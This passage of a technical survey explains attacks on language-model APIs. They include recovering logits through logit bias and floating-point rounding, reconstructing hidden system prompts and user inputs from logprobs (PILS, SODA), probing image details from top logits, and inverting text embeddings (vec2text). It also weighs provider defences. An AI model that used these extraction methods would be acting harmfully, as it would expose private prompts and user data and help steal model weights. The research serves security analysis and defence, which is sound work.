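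Interfaces can also give different answers to identical requests. OpenAI's API did this when Finlayson and colleagues tested it, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between them to identify which version of the output they had received, which left room for only three new tokens per query. With four versions to tell apart, their estimate rose to 133,000 queries per vector.

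### One visible logprob

If the interface shows only the top logprob, the attacker can't see a biased token and the reference together. But the bias changes the token's probability in a predictable way. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), which used OpenAI's logprobs to search for prompts that make a model write a chosen text, gives the formula. If a bias of B raises a token's probability to p′, its original probability was

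$$p = \frac{p'}{e^{B}(1-p') + p'}$$

In the example, the bias of 5 raises the third token's probability to 0.936, from which the formula recovers the original 0.090. The attacker needs a B large enough for the interface to show the token, but not so large that p′ comes too close to 1 and rounding errors overwhelm 1 − p′.

Carlini and colleagues also considered a stricter interface that shows only one logprob and allows a bias of only 0 or −1. A bias of −1 can't bring an unlikely token into view, but it lowers that token's probability and raises the top token's. In the example, lowering the third token's logit by 1 raises the top token's probability from 0.665 to 0.705, so the attacker can calculate that the third token's probability was 0.090. The method is imprecise because lowering an unlikely token's logit barely changes the top token's probability.

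### Only the winning token

An attacker can also rebuild logits without any logprobs. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the smallest bias that gets another token picked equals the gap between its logit and the top one. *Language Model Inversion* describes how to find this bias by halving the range of possible values with each query. Suppose the attacker knows that a token's gap is between 0 and 10. If the token is picked with a bias of 5 and then 2.5, but not with 1.25 or 1.875, the gap is between 1.875 and 2.5.

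Testing one token at a time is slow because each reply is only a yes or a no. Carlini and colleagues instead bias up to 300 tokens at once. If the model returns token k, that token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other, so a single reply gives an inequality for each of the other tokens. They choose the biases to give every token a roughly equal chance of being returned, because a reply the attacker could have predicted adds no information.

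The study measured precision as the number of bits on which the recovered and true logits agreed, on average:

| What the interface shows | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Solving for all five tokens together | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Winning token | Halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
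| Winning token | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Winning token | Many tokens, with balanced chances | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In theory, solving for all five tokens takes only 0.2 queries per logit, but rounding errors forced Carlini and colleagues to repeat queries. When the interface hides every logprob, their best attack needs about 15 times as many queries and is somewhat less precise. They calculate that this is within a factor of two of the minimum, because a choice among 300 tokens reveals at most 8.2 bits.

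### What rounding gives away

All of these methods recover only the differences between logits. In exact arithmetic nobody could learn more from the interface, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token wins under any bias. But computers round their results, and Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use the rounding to recover the constant from the winning tokens alone.

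The tested software adds biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. For example, it is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above.

Chen and Gong give the example of two tokens with logits (30, 28). Subtracting 0.125 from both gives (29.875, 27.875), which produces exactly the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second, so in exact arithmetic the second would be higher by 3 × 2⁻²¹ in both cases.

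- With (30, 28), the first token's score becomes 32 and the second's should be 32 + 3 × 2⁻²¹. That excess is only three-eighths of the spacing above 32, so the computer rounds it away. The scores tie, and if the software settles ties in favour of the first token, the first token wins.
- With (29.875, 27.875), the first token's score becomes 31.875. The second token's excess is now three-quarters of the spacing below 32, so the computer rounds it up to a full step, and the second token wins.

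A single reply can distinguish two sets of logits that produce identical probabilities. To find a logit's value, the attacker first measures the gap between two tokens' logits, then uses biases to move both across a power of two, where the spacing between floating-point numbers changes. The bias needed to reach that point reveals the original logit. This takes at most 52 queries, including two to choose the tokens. The attacker can then calculate all the other logits from this one and the gaps between them.

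Chen and Gong tested the attack on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used open-source programs for running models. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered the exact logits for all 128 inputs on each program. This took about 118 queries per input on average, rather than 52, because the attacker had to search two ranges and sometimes try other tokens.

The proof that the attack works assumes that:

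- the logits stay the same from one query to the next
- the software converts each bias separately and adds it in a single, correctly rounded step
- it always picks the highest score and settles ties in a fixed order
- the attacker knows a range that contains the logits and that the permitted biases can work with.

In tests on 11 models with a single preselected range, the attack was right in all 504 cases where the logits lay within that range. In the 200 cases where they did not, it gave 103 wrong answers and 97 with no result. Logits may be unstable on a commercial service, because providers process many customers' requests in batches of varying size. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size from 1 to 4, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits changed, although each was correct for its own batch size. They did not test a commercial API.

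The constant is also of limited value to an attacker who wants to copy the model. The attacker can recover the output layer W, minus a row that all tokens share, from the gaps between logits alone. A copy of W without that row would give the same probabilities. On a tiny model with 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, Chen and Gong also recovered the shared row, which completed W up to the unknown matrix G.

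The proposed fix is to subtract the highest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both sets of logits in the example then become (0, −2), and no bias can distinguish them. In the experiment, sets of logits that differed only by a constant gave different winners in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons, and the fix removed all of these differences. Subtracting the maximum after adding the bias removed none of them, because the rounding had already happened.

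The fix has little effect on ordinary use. It did not change the chosen token under any of 9,216 random biases, though it did in 369 of 3,168 cases where the researchers had set the bias to produce a near-tie. It can also change the effect of repetition penalties, which discourage a model from repeating itself and can depend on the constant. The fix doesn't hide the gaps, so it doesn't protect against the earlier attacks.

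### Defences and what they cost

The surest defence is to remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover all the logits without it, though Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature settings might also leak them. Even without logit bias, the visible logprobs narrow down the whole distribution. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that the remaining uncertainty equals the total probability of the hidden tokens. If the top 20 tokens have 98% of the probability, any two distributions that fit the visible numbers can differ by at most 2%. The visible logprobs could still be useful for distillation, but they don't give an attacker the thousands of individual logits needed to find the span.

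A milder option is to replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model may not write. Customers could still ban words but could no longer make a token slightly more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues say this would stop their attack. The provider should still keep the list short or calculate logprobs without applying it, because an attacker who bans the most likely tokens might otherwise see the logprobs of the next most likely ones.

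A provider could also keep both features but refuse requests that use them together. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Customers lose little, but an attacker with enough money can still rebuild the logits from the top token alone.

Rate limits would work by stopping anyone from learning h logits for the same prompt. The provider can't base the limit on the model's true h, because the limit would then reveal h. Since an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, the provider would also have to record and pool every customer's queries, which is a privacy risk. Providers could instead look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often evaded such detectors.

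Adding enough random noise to the logits would stop the attack too, but it would make the logprobs less accurate for everyone. A little noise may not be enough, since compressing LLaMA 7B's weights to 4 bits made no difference to the attack.

Other defences change the model itself. The attack works because the output layer is narrower than the vocabulary, so a designer could block it by adding a layer wider than the vocabulary, followed by a nonlinear step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would then have more than 10 billion entries. Finlayson and colleagues point to other architectures that avoid the bottleneck, but the provider would have to train a new model to use one.

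A less demanding defense is a decoy, in which the provider adds extra columns to W and feeds them random noise. The noise is weak enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but strong enough to make the extra columns look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The decoy misleads attackers about the model's size but doesn't stop them from rebuilding its logits.

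### What providers changed, and what they expose now

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the list of top logprobs. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* says this change was in force by March 2024. A bias could still change which token the model wrote, so the slower attacks remained possible. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on these attacks being slow, and warned that someone could do the expensive work of finding the span once and publish the result for others to use. More than a year later, Nazir and colleagues still described OpenAI's API as open to the halving method. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also made the attack harder or more expensive, but do not describe how.

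In late 2026, OpenAI's reference page still lists both settings, but with a warning that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists "low" as the lowest reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 returns logprobs only when reasoning effort is "none", so if GPT-6 Astra follows the same rule, it never returns them. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, lists logprobs among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects.

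Logit bias also appears to be disappearing from reasoning models. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its cloud platform, Azure, listed both logit bias and logprobs as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Some other models offered only one of the two. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tested gpt-5-chat-latest and found that it accepted logit bias and temperature but not logprobs. Those two settings are in principle enough for the attacks that use only the winning token. Customers who want both logit bias and logprobs may still be able to use older models, since OpenAI's model list from the GPT-6 period includes gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o without marking them as deprecated.

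Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) show in *What do your logits know?* that top logits can reveal details of an image that do not appear in the question. They say that many frontier APIs expose the top 20 logits. That number matches OpenAI's documented maximum, but the claim is probably too broad for the newest models. The developer's complaint about Google's newest Gemini models also suggests narrower access.

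Other services still offer more. The API specification of Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, includes both logit bias and logprobs, although some models may not support them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) obtained the top 20 logprobs for positions in the prompt itself from a service called Tinker, using the open models Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-30B. Exposing logprobs matters less for open models, because anyone can download the weights. An attacker could still use logprobs to learn about a hidden prompt or the changes in a privately retrained version.

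### What customers lose

Logit bias lets customers ban unwanted words, restrict a reply to a few permitted answers or adjust a model that they can't retrain. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) looks for one list of biases, applied at every step, that makes a model's replies score better on a chosen measure without changing its weights. This works best if the ideal correction is similar throughout the text.

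Researchers also use logprobs to evaluate models. Some models prefer certain answers, such as option A, whatever the question. *RBCorr* (2026) measures this preference by averaging each option's logprob over a set of questions in which every option is correct equally often. An unbiased model would give equal averages, so the method uses the differences to correct the model's answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training* scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the logprobs of the answer letters. One model's output format did not allow this, so the researchers searched its written replies for the answer using ten text patterns and excluded replies with no match from their accuracy figures.

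Hiding logits hinders outside auditors who want to check which model a provider is really serving. Finlayson and colleagues' test for silent updates and relabelled open models needs many logits from the same prompt, so an auditor must rebuild them the same way someone stealing the model would. OpenAI's change in 2024 slowed such audits but didn't prevent them. Without logprobs or logit bias, customers can't run the test and have to rely on the provider's word or on differences in the model's text.

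Full probabilities also help attackers distill a model and recover hidden prompts, which gives providers a stronger reason to withdraw both features than the theft of one layer does.

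## Recovering prompts and user inputs from next-token probabilities

An application's developer can hide a system prompt from users, but the model takes it as input, so it affects every next-token probability in the reply. Most prompt inversion methods train a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the prompt from those probabilities.

The last hidden state can reflect every token of the prompt, and the model doesn't have to discard details that are irrelevant to the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, which tends to preserve the information already in the vector.

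Suppose one user writes "My dog is limping. Should I call someone?" and another writes "My boiler is leaking. Should I call someone?" With invented figures, the model's predictions might look like this:

| Next token | Probability (dog) | Logprob (dog) | Probability (boiler) | Logprob (boiler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| Poor | 0.002 | −6.2 | 0.00003 | −10.4 |
| Turn | 0.00001 | −11.5 | 0.004 | −5.5 |

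Both users see "Yes". The two probabilities of "Poor" differ by less than 0.002, but the logprobs differ by more than 4, which is why inverters use logprobs.

Morris and colleagues, who introduced this attack in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long a word continues to affect next-token probabilities. They replaced one early word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities from Meta's Llama-2 7B for the two versions. As more text followed the replaced word, the most likely tokens soon had almost the same probabilities in both, but many bits of the stored probabilities still differed. This proves only that a trace of the word remains, since a changed bit in a tiny probability may not be useful to an attacker.

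### Training a model to read the probabilities

Morris and colleagues used T5-base, a model with 222 million parameters, as their inverter. Its encoder reads a sequence and its decoder generates one. Because T5 takes text as input, they split the list of 32,000 logprobs into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, passed each piece through a small network, and gave T5 the results as if they were the embeddings of 42 tokens. T5 then generated a prompt.

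The training data, Instructions-2M, consists of 2.33 million prompts from public collections, about 1.8 million of them from the LaMini collection. The researchers ran each prompt through Llama-2 7B, recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and trained T5 to produce the prompt from those probabilities. This procedure doesn't require access to the attacked model's weights.

The inverter exactly recovered 27% of prompts held out from the same collections. Its token F1, which measures how many tokens the true and reconstructed prompts share regardless of order, was 78 out of 100. For the chat version of the model, the best figures were 23% and 76. A similar inverter trained on the text of the replies reached an F1 of 65 but recovered no prompt exactly, so the probabilities helped mainly with the precise wording.

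The researchers also tried asking the model for its prompt, using 20 hand-written requests. The best request recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the basic Llama-2, more than the inverter did. None of the 20 recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version, which is closer to what companies deploy.

An attacker using the inverter would usually learn the subject of a question but rarely the name of the person in it. The inverter's mistakes were often plausible. Given a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* was published, it produced a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a test with personal details inserted into prompts, it recovered up to 87% of country names but at most 6% of first names and 2% of surnames.

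### When only some probabilities are visible

Morris and colleagues also tested the inverter with only some of the next-token probabilities, in a smaller experiment with prompts of at most 16 tokens. Token F1 was 60 with all the probabilities and 39 with the top 1,000, even though those tokens held 98% of the total probability on average. It was 21.5 with the top 100 and 17.3 with the top 10, the same as with only the top one. The inverter had probably learned nothing from the other nine probabilities and was guessing words that are common in prompts.

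In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) got much more out of the top 10 logits by searching for the prompt instead of training an inverter. Their algorithm, SODA, needs the model's weights. It starts with an even blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position of the prompt, then adjusts the blend by gradient descent to bring the logits it produces closer to the observed ones. At each step, it also takes the token with the largest share of the blend at every position and checks whether the resulting prompt reproduces the observed logits.

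They tried this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with prompts of one to three random tokens. They recovered 35% of the prompts from the top 10 logits for one output token, 86% from the top 10 for each of ten output tokens, and 99.9% from all the logits for one output token. An attacker can therefore make up for not seeing the other logits by collecting the top ones for more output tokens, at least when prompts are very short.

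Sampling settings also change the probabilities that an attacker can observe. Morris and colleagues' inverter worked best at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and worse at higher or lower temperatures. But temperature only divides every logit by a constant, so an attacker who knows the constant can undo the change, apart from rounding, by multiplying the gaps between logprobs by it. Top-k and top-p sampling are more effective defenses because they discard unlikely tokens, and the inverter worked well only with almost the entire distribution.

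Returning only text at temperature 0 does not fully protect prompts, although Morris and colleagues concluded that it was the only foolproof defense. If the interface also accepts logit biases, an attacker can reconstruct the probabilities from the tokens the model outputs. Even without logit biases, Skapars and colleagues recovered 17% of their very short prompts from 100 tokens of temperature-0 text.

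### Reading several steps of the reply

The original inverter used the probabilities for only one token. Nazir and colleagues reasoned that some parts of a prompt affect the output only later in the reply, so they designed PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which uses logprobs from many steps. Full lists of logprobs for every step would be expensive to collect and too long for T5 to process, so PILS first compresses each list.

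The compression relies on the low rank of the logits. If w_i is the row of the output layer W for token i, x is the last hidden state, and V is a reference token, then

$$\log p_i - \log p_V = (w_i - w_V)^{\top} x$$

The normalising term cancels, which leaves a linear function of the hidden state x. With h tokens besides the reference, the attacker gets h such functions of the h entries in x. If these functions are independent, they contain all the information in the full list of probabilities. The attacker knows only the product of x and an unknown h by h matrix, but an inverter can learn to use this product.

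The toy model from the first section shows how this works and how it can fail. A hidden state (a, b) gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. With the fourth token as the reference, the differences for the other three are b − a, 2b − 2a and 2b − a. For the hidden state (1, 2), these are 1, 2 and 3. We can work out a and b from the first and third differences, but not from the first and second, because the second is always twice the first. Nazir and colleagues suspect that real models have similar near-duplicates, so they use h + 100 randomly chosen tokens instead of the first h.

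The whole attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the logprobs of the chosen tokens and the reference token at each of the first 16 or 32 steps of the reply.
2. Subtracting the reference logprob turns each step into a vector of about h numbers.
3. A small network resizes these vectors, and T5-base reads them in order, as if each were the embedding of a token.
4. T5 writes the prompt.

For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that one step takes about 4,600 logprobs, compared with 100,277 for the original method. An attacker could therefore collect 21 steps with fewer logprobs than the original method needs for one.

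They trained their inverters on Instructions-2M and tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on two collections outside the training data. One contains requests for code, and the other contains people's messages to an assistant, which Anthropic collected to study helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | Code requests | Anthropic messages |
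|---|---|---|---|
| Original inverter, tuned for this model | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Inverter that reads only text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, trained and tested on 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 16 and tested on 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 and tested on 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

In each column, the best PILS result is about 2 to 3.5 times the best earlier one. The largest gain is on code requests, where PILS scores 60%, compared with 17% for a method that reads only text and 8% for the original logprob inverter. On unfamiliar prompts, PILS with a single step is no better than the tuned original inverter, so the extra steps account for most of the gain.

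Increasing the number of generation steps from 16 to 32 more than doubled the success rate on code requests, without retraining. Chat models often begin by restating the request. In one example, the user asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, and the first sentence of the reply repeated nearly all of the request. That sentence is about 20 tokens long, so an inverter that stops at 16 misses the end. In another example, the hidden word "afraid" became recoverable when the reply reached "fear".

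Some of what PILS gains from longer replies is thus also visible in the text. But the match between the hidden word and the reply is not always so obvious. PILS could recover the hidden word "felt" when the reply reached "have", from which a human reader could infer very little.

On the basic Llama 2, the best hand-written request recovered more prompts exactly than PILS did on both unfamiliar collections. It recovered 61.5% of the code requests and 64.5% of the Anthropic messages, compared with 48% and 35% for PILS. Inversion is most useful against models that won't repeat their prompts.

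### Unfamiliar prompts and models

The drop from 51% to 13% between the first and last columns shows how much a trained inverter depends on having seen similar prompts. Part of the difficulty is getting the length right. The Anthropic messages averaged 17.9 tokens, but the original inverter's reconstructions averaged 39.5. Newer models may also be harder targets. Against Llama 3 Instruct, PILS recovered 33% of the familiar prompts, 22% of the code requests and 5% of the Anthropic messages. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because of Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training.

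System messages, the secret attackers are most likely to want, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues tested two public collections of system messages, asking the model only "Who are you?" Token F1 was 38 on one collection and 34 on the other, compared with 89 for familiar user prompts. BLEU, which scores matching runs of words, was about 8 and 11 out of 100, so the reconstructions contained some of the right vocabulary but little of the wording. Nazir and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to training that discourages models from revealing system messages.

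Unfamiliar style probably matters too, because retraining part of the inverter on just 50 examples from each collection raised F1 to 51 and 44. The reconstructions are still rough, and one of the test sets had only 29 messages.

Inverters also transfer poorly from one model to another. When Morris and colleagues applied the inverter for Llama-2 7B Chat to the 13B and 70B versions, token F1 fell from 76 to about 43. They describe transfer between sizes as working reasonably well, while *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a text-only method, calls it poor. "Poor" seems fairer, since an F1 of 43 on ordinary prompts is only a little better than PILS achieved on system messages.

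An inverter trained on one model can't directly use logprobs from a model in another family, because their vocabularies differ. Nazir and colleagues get around this by using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, about 24,000 for Llama 2 and Mistral. They find the Llama 2 hidden state that best reproduces Mistral's logprobs on those tokens, then give the inverter the output that Llama 2 would have produced from that state. On familiar kinds of prompt, token F1 was 38 for Mistral, compared with 84 for the model the inverter was trained on. An inverter that used only text scored 61 on Mistral. The researchers suggest that PILS relies on quirks of one model's probabilities, whereas a text-based inverter has to learn clues that hold more generally.

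### Searching without training prompts

SODA needs no training prompts, so it can help show whether the failures come from the inverter or from missing information. Skapars and colleagues tested it on prompts of 1 to 10 random tokens, giving it all the logits for one output token of TinyStories-33M. It recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly, while an inverter trained on 400,000 random prompts recovered 3.9%. The logits therefore contained enough information to recover most of the prompts, but the trained inverter could not use it. On excerpts from children's stories, SODA recovered 95.7% exactly.

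SODA also recovers far fewer prompts as they get longer. On the same small model, it recovered 87% of random prompts with 7 tokens but only 14% of those with 10. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, it recovered 94% at 3 tokens, 3% at 7 and none at 10. The longest natural prompt it recovered, using 100 parallel searches from different starting points, had 17 tokens.

SODA did not exactly recover any prompt when tested on realistic text of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal details. It recovered 139 private tokens in their correct positions, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers, but these were less than 1% of the private tokens in the test.

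The searches seem to fail because the right prompt is hard to find, not because many prompts produce the same logits. In tests with short prompts and access to all the logits, every prompt that matched was the true one. That makes SODA better suited to auditing than to theft. A company accused of producing a harmful output could look for a short prompt that produces the logits, and a match would be strong evidence. A failed search would be much weaker evidence, since the prompt might be longer than those tried.

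Attackers can have a model's weights without knowing the prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* notes that Qwen and DeepSeek publish their models' weights and also offer public web services. Attackers can also get the weights behind an application that adds a private system prompt to an open model. But system prompts are usually much longer than anything SODA has recovered.

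### What the top logits show about an image

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple tested which facts about an image they could read from a model's numerical outputs when the model had answered only yes or no, rather than trying to reconstruct the input. They used three models that accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. Each model received a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", with an instruction to reply in one word. Some pictures were computer-drawn scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs.

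To read an attribute, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an array. They compared three sources of numbers:

- The hidden states at each layer.
- Tuned-lens trajectories. A tuned lens translates the hidden state at each layer into a provisional set of logits, and a trajectory follows the logits of chosen tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", from layer to layer.
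- The top final logits, from two up to about 15 times the number of layers.

They also simulated an API that shows only the top 20 logits for each reply, by replacing every hidden logit with the smallest visible one. In the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the drawn scenes, the target is the object named in the question.

| What the probe reads | Target's colour (chance 0.12) | Target's size (chance 0.50) | Average error in counting other objects (baseline 2.00) |
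|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "No" trajectories | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Simulated top-20 API | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The trajectories and the row marked "twice as many" contain the same number of values, so the comparison is fair. The final logits did better on colour and equally well on size, and unlike the trajectories, they don't require access to the model's internals. A small neural network could recover more information from the trajectories than the linear probe did, particularly about the background.

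The logits for "yes" and "no" reveal little beyond the model's answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used only these two logits from Qwen3-VL-8B to predict how much noise they had added to an image, the error was 0.78, compared with 1.00 for a baseline guess. This result is weaker than their claim that two logits allow accurate predictions. The error fell to 0.10 when they included other spellings of "yes" and "no".

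Less information leaks about objects that the question doesn't mention. In the simulated top-20 API, probes for the colour, size, material and shape of background objects never exceeded 0.57 on any of the three models, where chance is 0.50. Results on the photographs were similar. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B detected whether the picture contained a person with 0.94 accuracy from the hidden states and 0.92 from several hundred logits, but only 0.58 from the top 20.

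The question sometimes names the colour, so a probe that detects "blue" may be picking up the question and not the image. When the question left out an attribute, probes still predicted it well above chance, though less accurately than when the question named it. The question always named the shape, so the high scores for shape, up to 1.00, don't show that the probes recovered anything from the image.

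A probe is also much weaker than an inverter. It chooses from a short list of answers that the attacker fixed in advance, and it needs labelled examples. In a test on two attributes, about 100 examples were enough to beat chance with 20 logits visible, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000. That is a small amount of data, but the attacker must have similar images and ask the same kind of question.

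### Obstacles on a real service

All these experiments used open models on the researchers' own machines, where probabilities are easy to obtain. PILS needs thousands of logprobs per step, so an API that returns only 20 doesn't provide enough unless it also accepts logit biases.

Training the inverter takes far more requests than using it. To repeat the 16-step experiment against gpt-3.5-turbo, an attacker would need about 2 million × 16 × 4,600, or nearly 150 billion, logprobs. OpenAI's interface allowed four new logprobs per request in early 2024, so training would take about 37 billion requests. Recovering a single hidden prompt with the trained inverter would take about 18,000 requests. The poor transfer between models therefore matters a great deal, because an inverter that worked on every model would need training only once, on an open model.

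The attacker must also receive logprobs computed from someone else's secret input. An API customer who receives logprobs normally wrote the system prompt or supplied the image, and users of an application built on the API usually see only text. The attack becomes realistic if the application passes logprobs on to its users, if someone obtains stored logprobs without the prompts, or if the provider adds its own hidden instructions to every request.

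Nazir and colleagues accept that removing logit bias would block their attack, but warn providers not to rely on the attack's cost, or on training models to keep secrets, to protect sensitive prompts. The top-20 results support a similar warning for images. Learning a single fact about an image, such as the colour of an object, takes far fewer numbers than recovering the whole input.

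## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

Next-token probabilities reveal the hidden state to an attacker only indirectly, through the output layer. Some systems expose the vectors themselves, often on the assumption that nobody can recover the text from them.

### Where the vectors go

Many of these vectors come from document search. A company cuts its documents into passages and sends them to an embedding service such as OpenAI's or Mistral's, which returns one vector per passage. The company stores the vectors in a database, which another firm may run. A search compares the query's vector with the stored ones and returns the index numbers of the closest passages, so the database firm never needs the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) points out that attackers can also find vectors in memory caches and in traffic between services.

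Running one model on several machines can expose hidden states to people other than their owner. In split inference, a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the hidden state of every token to a server, which runs the rest. Other systems spread the layers over many hosts. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that outside auditors may also read hidden states to detect false or unsafe answers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) mentions search systems that save the hidden states of sensitive documents for reuse.

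The hosts usually know the model's weights. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* notes that most distributed systems run open models, because distributing a proprietary model would reveal its weights to every participant.

Hidden states are much easier to invert than embeddings because split inference sends one vector per token, while an embedding condenses a whole passage into one vector.

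### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Most recent work on embeddings builds on vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The attacker has a stolen embedding e and can query the embedding model φ, but does not know its weights. The goal is to find the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

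The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attacker trains two T5 models and proceeds as follows:

1. The first model reads e and writes a guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding.
3. The second model reads both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a corrected text.
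4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the cosine stops rising.

In one example, the hidden sentence was about the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had his name right but gave the date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original's. The fourth version matched the original exactly, including the punctuation.

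The comparison in step 3 is essential. After 50 rounds, a model given the embeddings of its own guesses had recovered 52% of texts exactly, while one that only edited the text had recovered 4%.

The next table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, by length. GTR-base is an open embedding model, and ada-002 was OpenAI's embedding model at the time.

| Embedding model | Average tokens | First guess | 50 rounds, one guess at a time | 50 rounds, several guesses in parallel |
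|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
| ada-002 | 32 | 0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| ada-002 | 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Exact recovery falls steeply with text length, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. Token F1 on the 81-token texts was 84. Morris and colleagues also tested clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented patient names. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

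*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed the weakness on longer texts. It also recovered some difficult passwords, even though a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture.

### Newer embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on two current commercial models and on GTR-base, then tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 per category. The figures are the percentages of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

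| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds and followed only one guess at a time. In the 2023 experiments, following several guesses in parallel more than doubled exact recovery on GTR-base and quadrupled it on ada-002. But the texts were very short, and many health questions may share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which could make them easier to recover. The researchers trained one attack per model, so the results do not show that OpenAI's embeddings are inherently easier to invert than Mistral's.

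Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, in which the attacker trains a text generator using public data and their own embedding model, then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the embeddings of their own model. In Zero2Text, an ordinary language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker learns the map during the attack by querying the victim's embedding model.

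### Translating stolen vectors

An attacker may steal a database of vectors without knowing which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the vectors alone can still reveal something about the documents. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from the unknown model into the space of a model the attacker can use. The translation relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar ways.

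The attacker needs only a large set of stolen vectors and a separate set of texts in the same language, which they embed with their own model. They then train two translators, F from the unknown space to the known one and G in the opposite direction. A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and F and G learn to fool it. That alone could match each passage with the wrong vector, so the training also penalises translations that change how similar passages are to one another, or that do not return to their starting point:

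$$G(F(u)) \approx u$$

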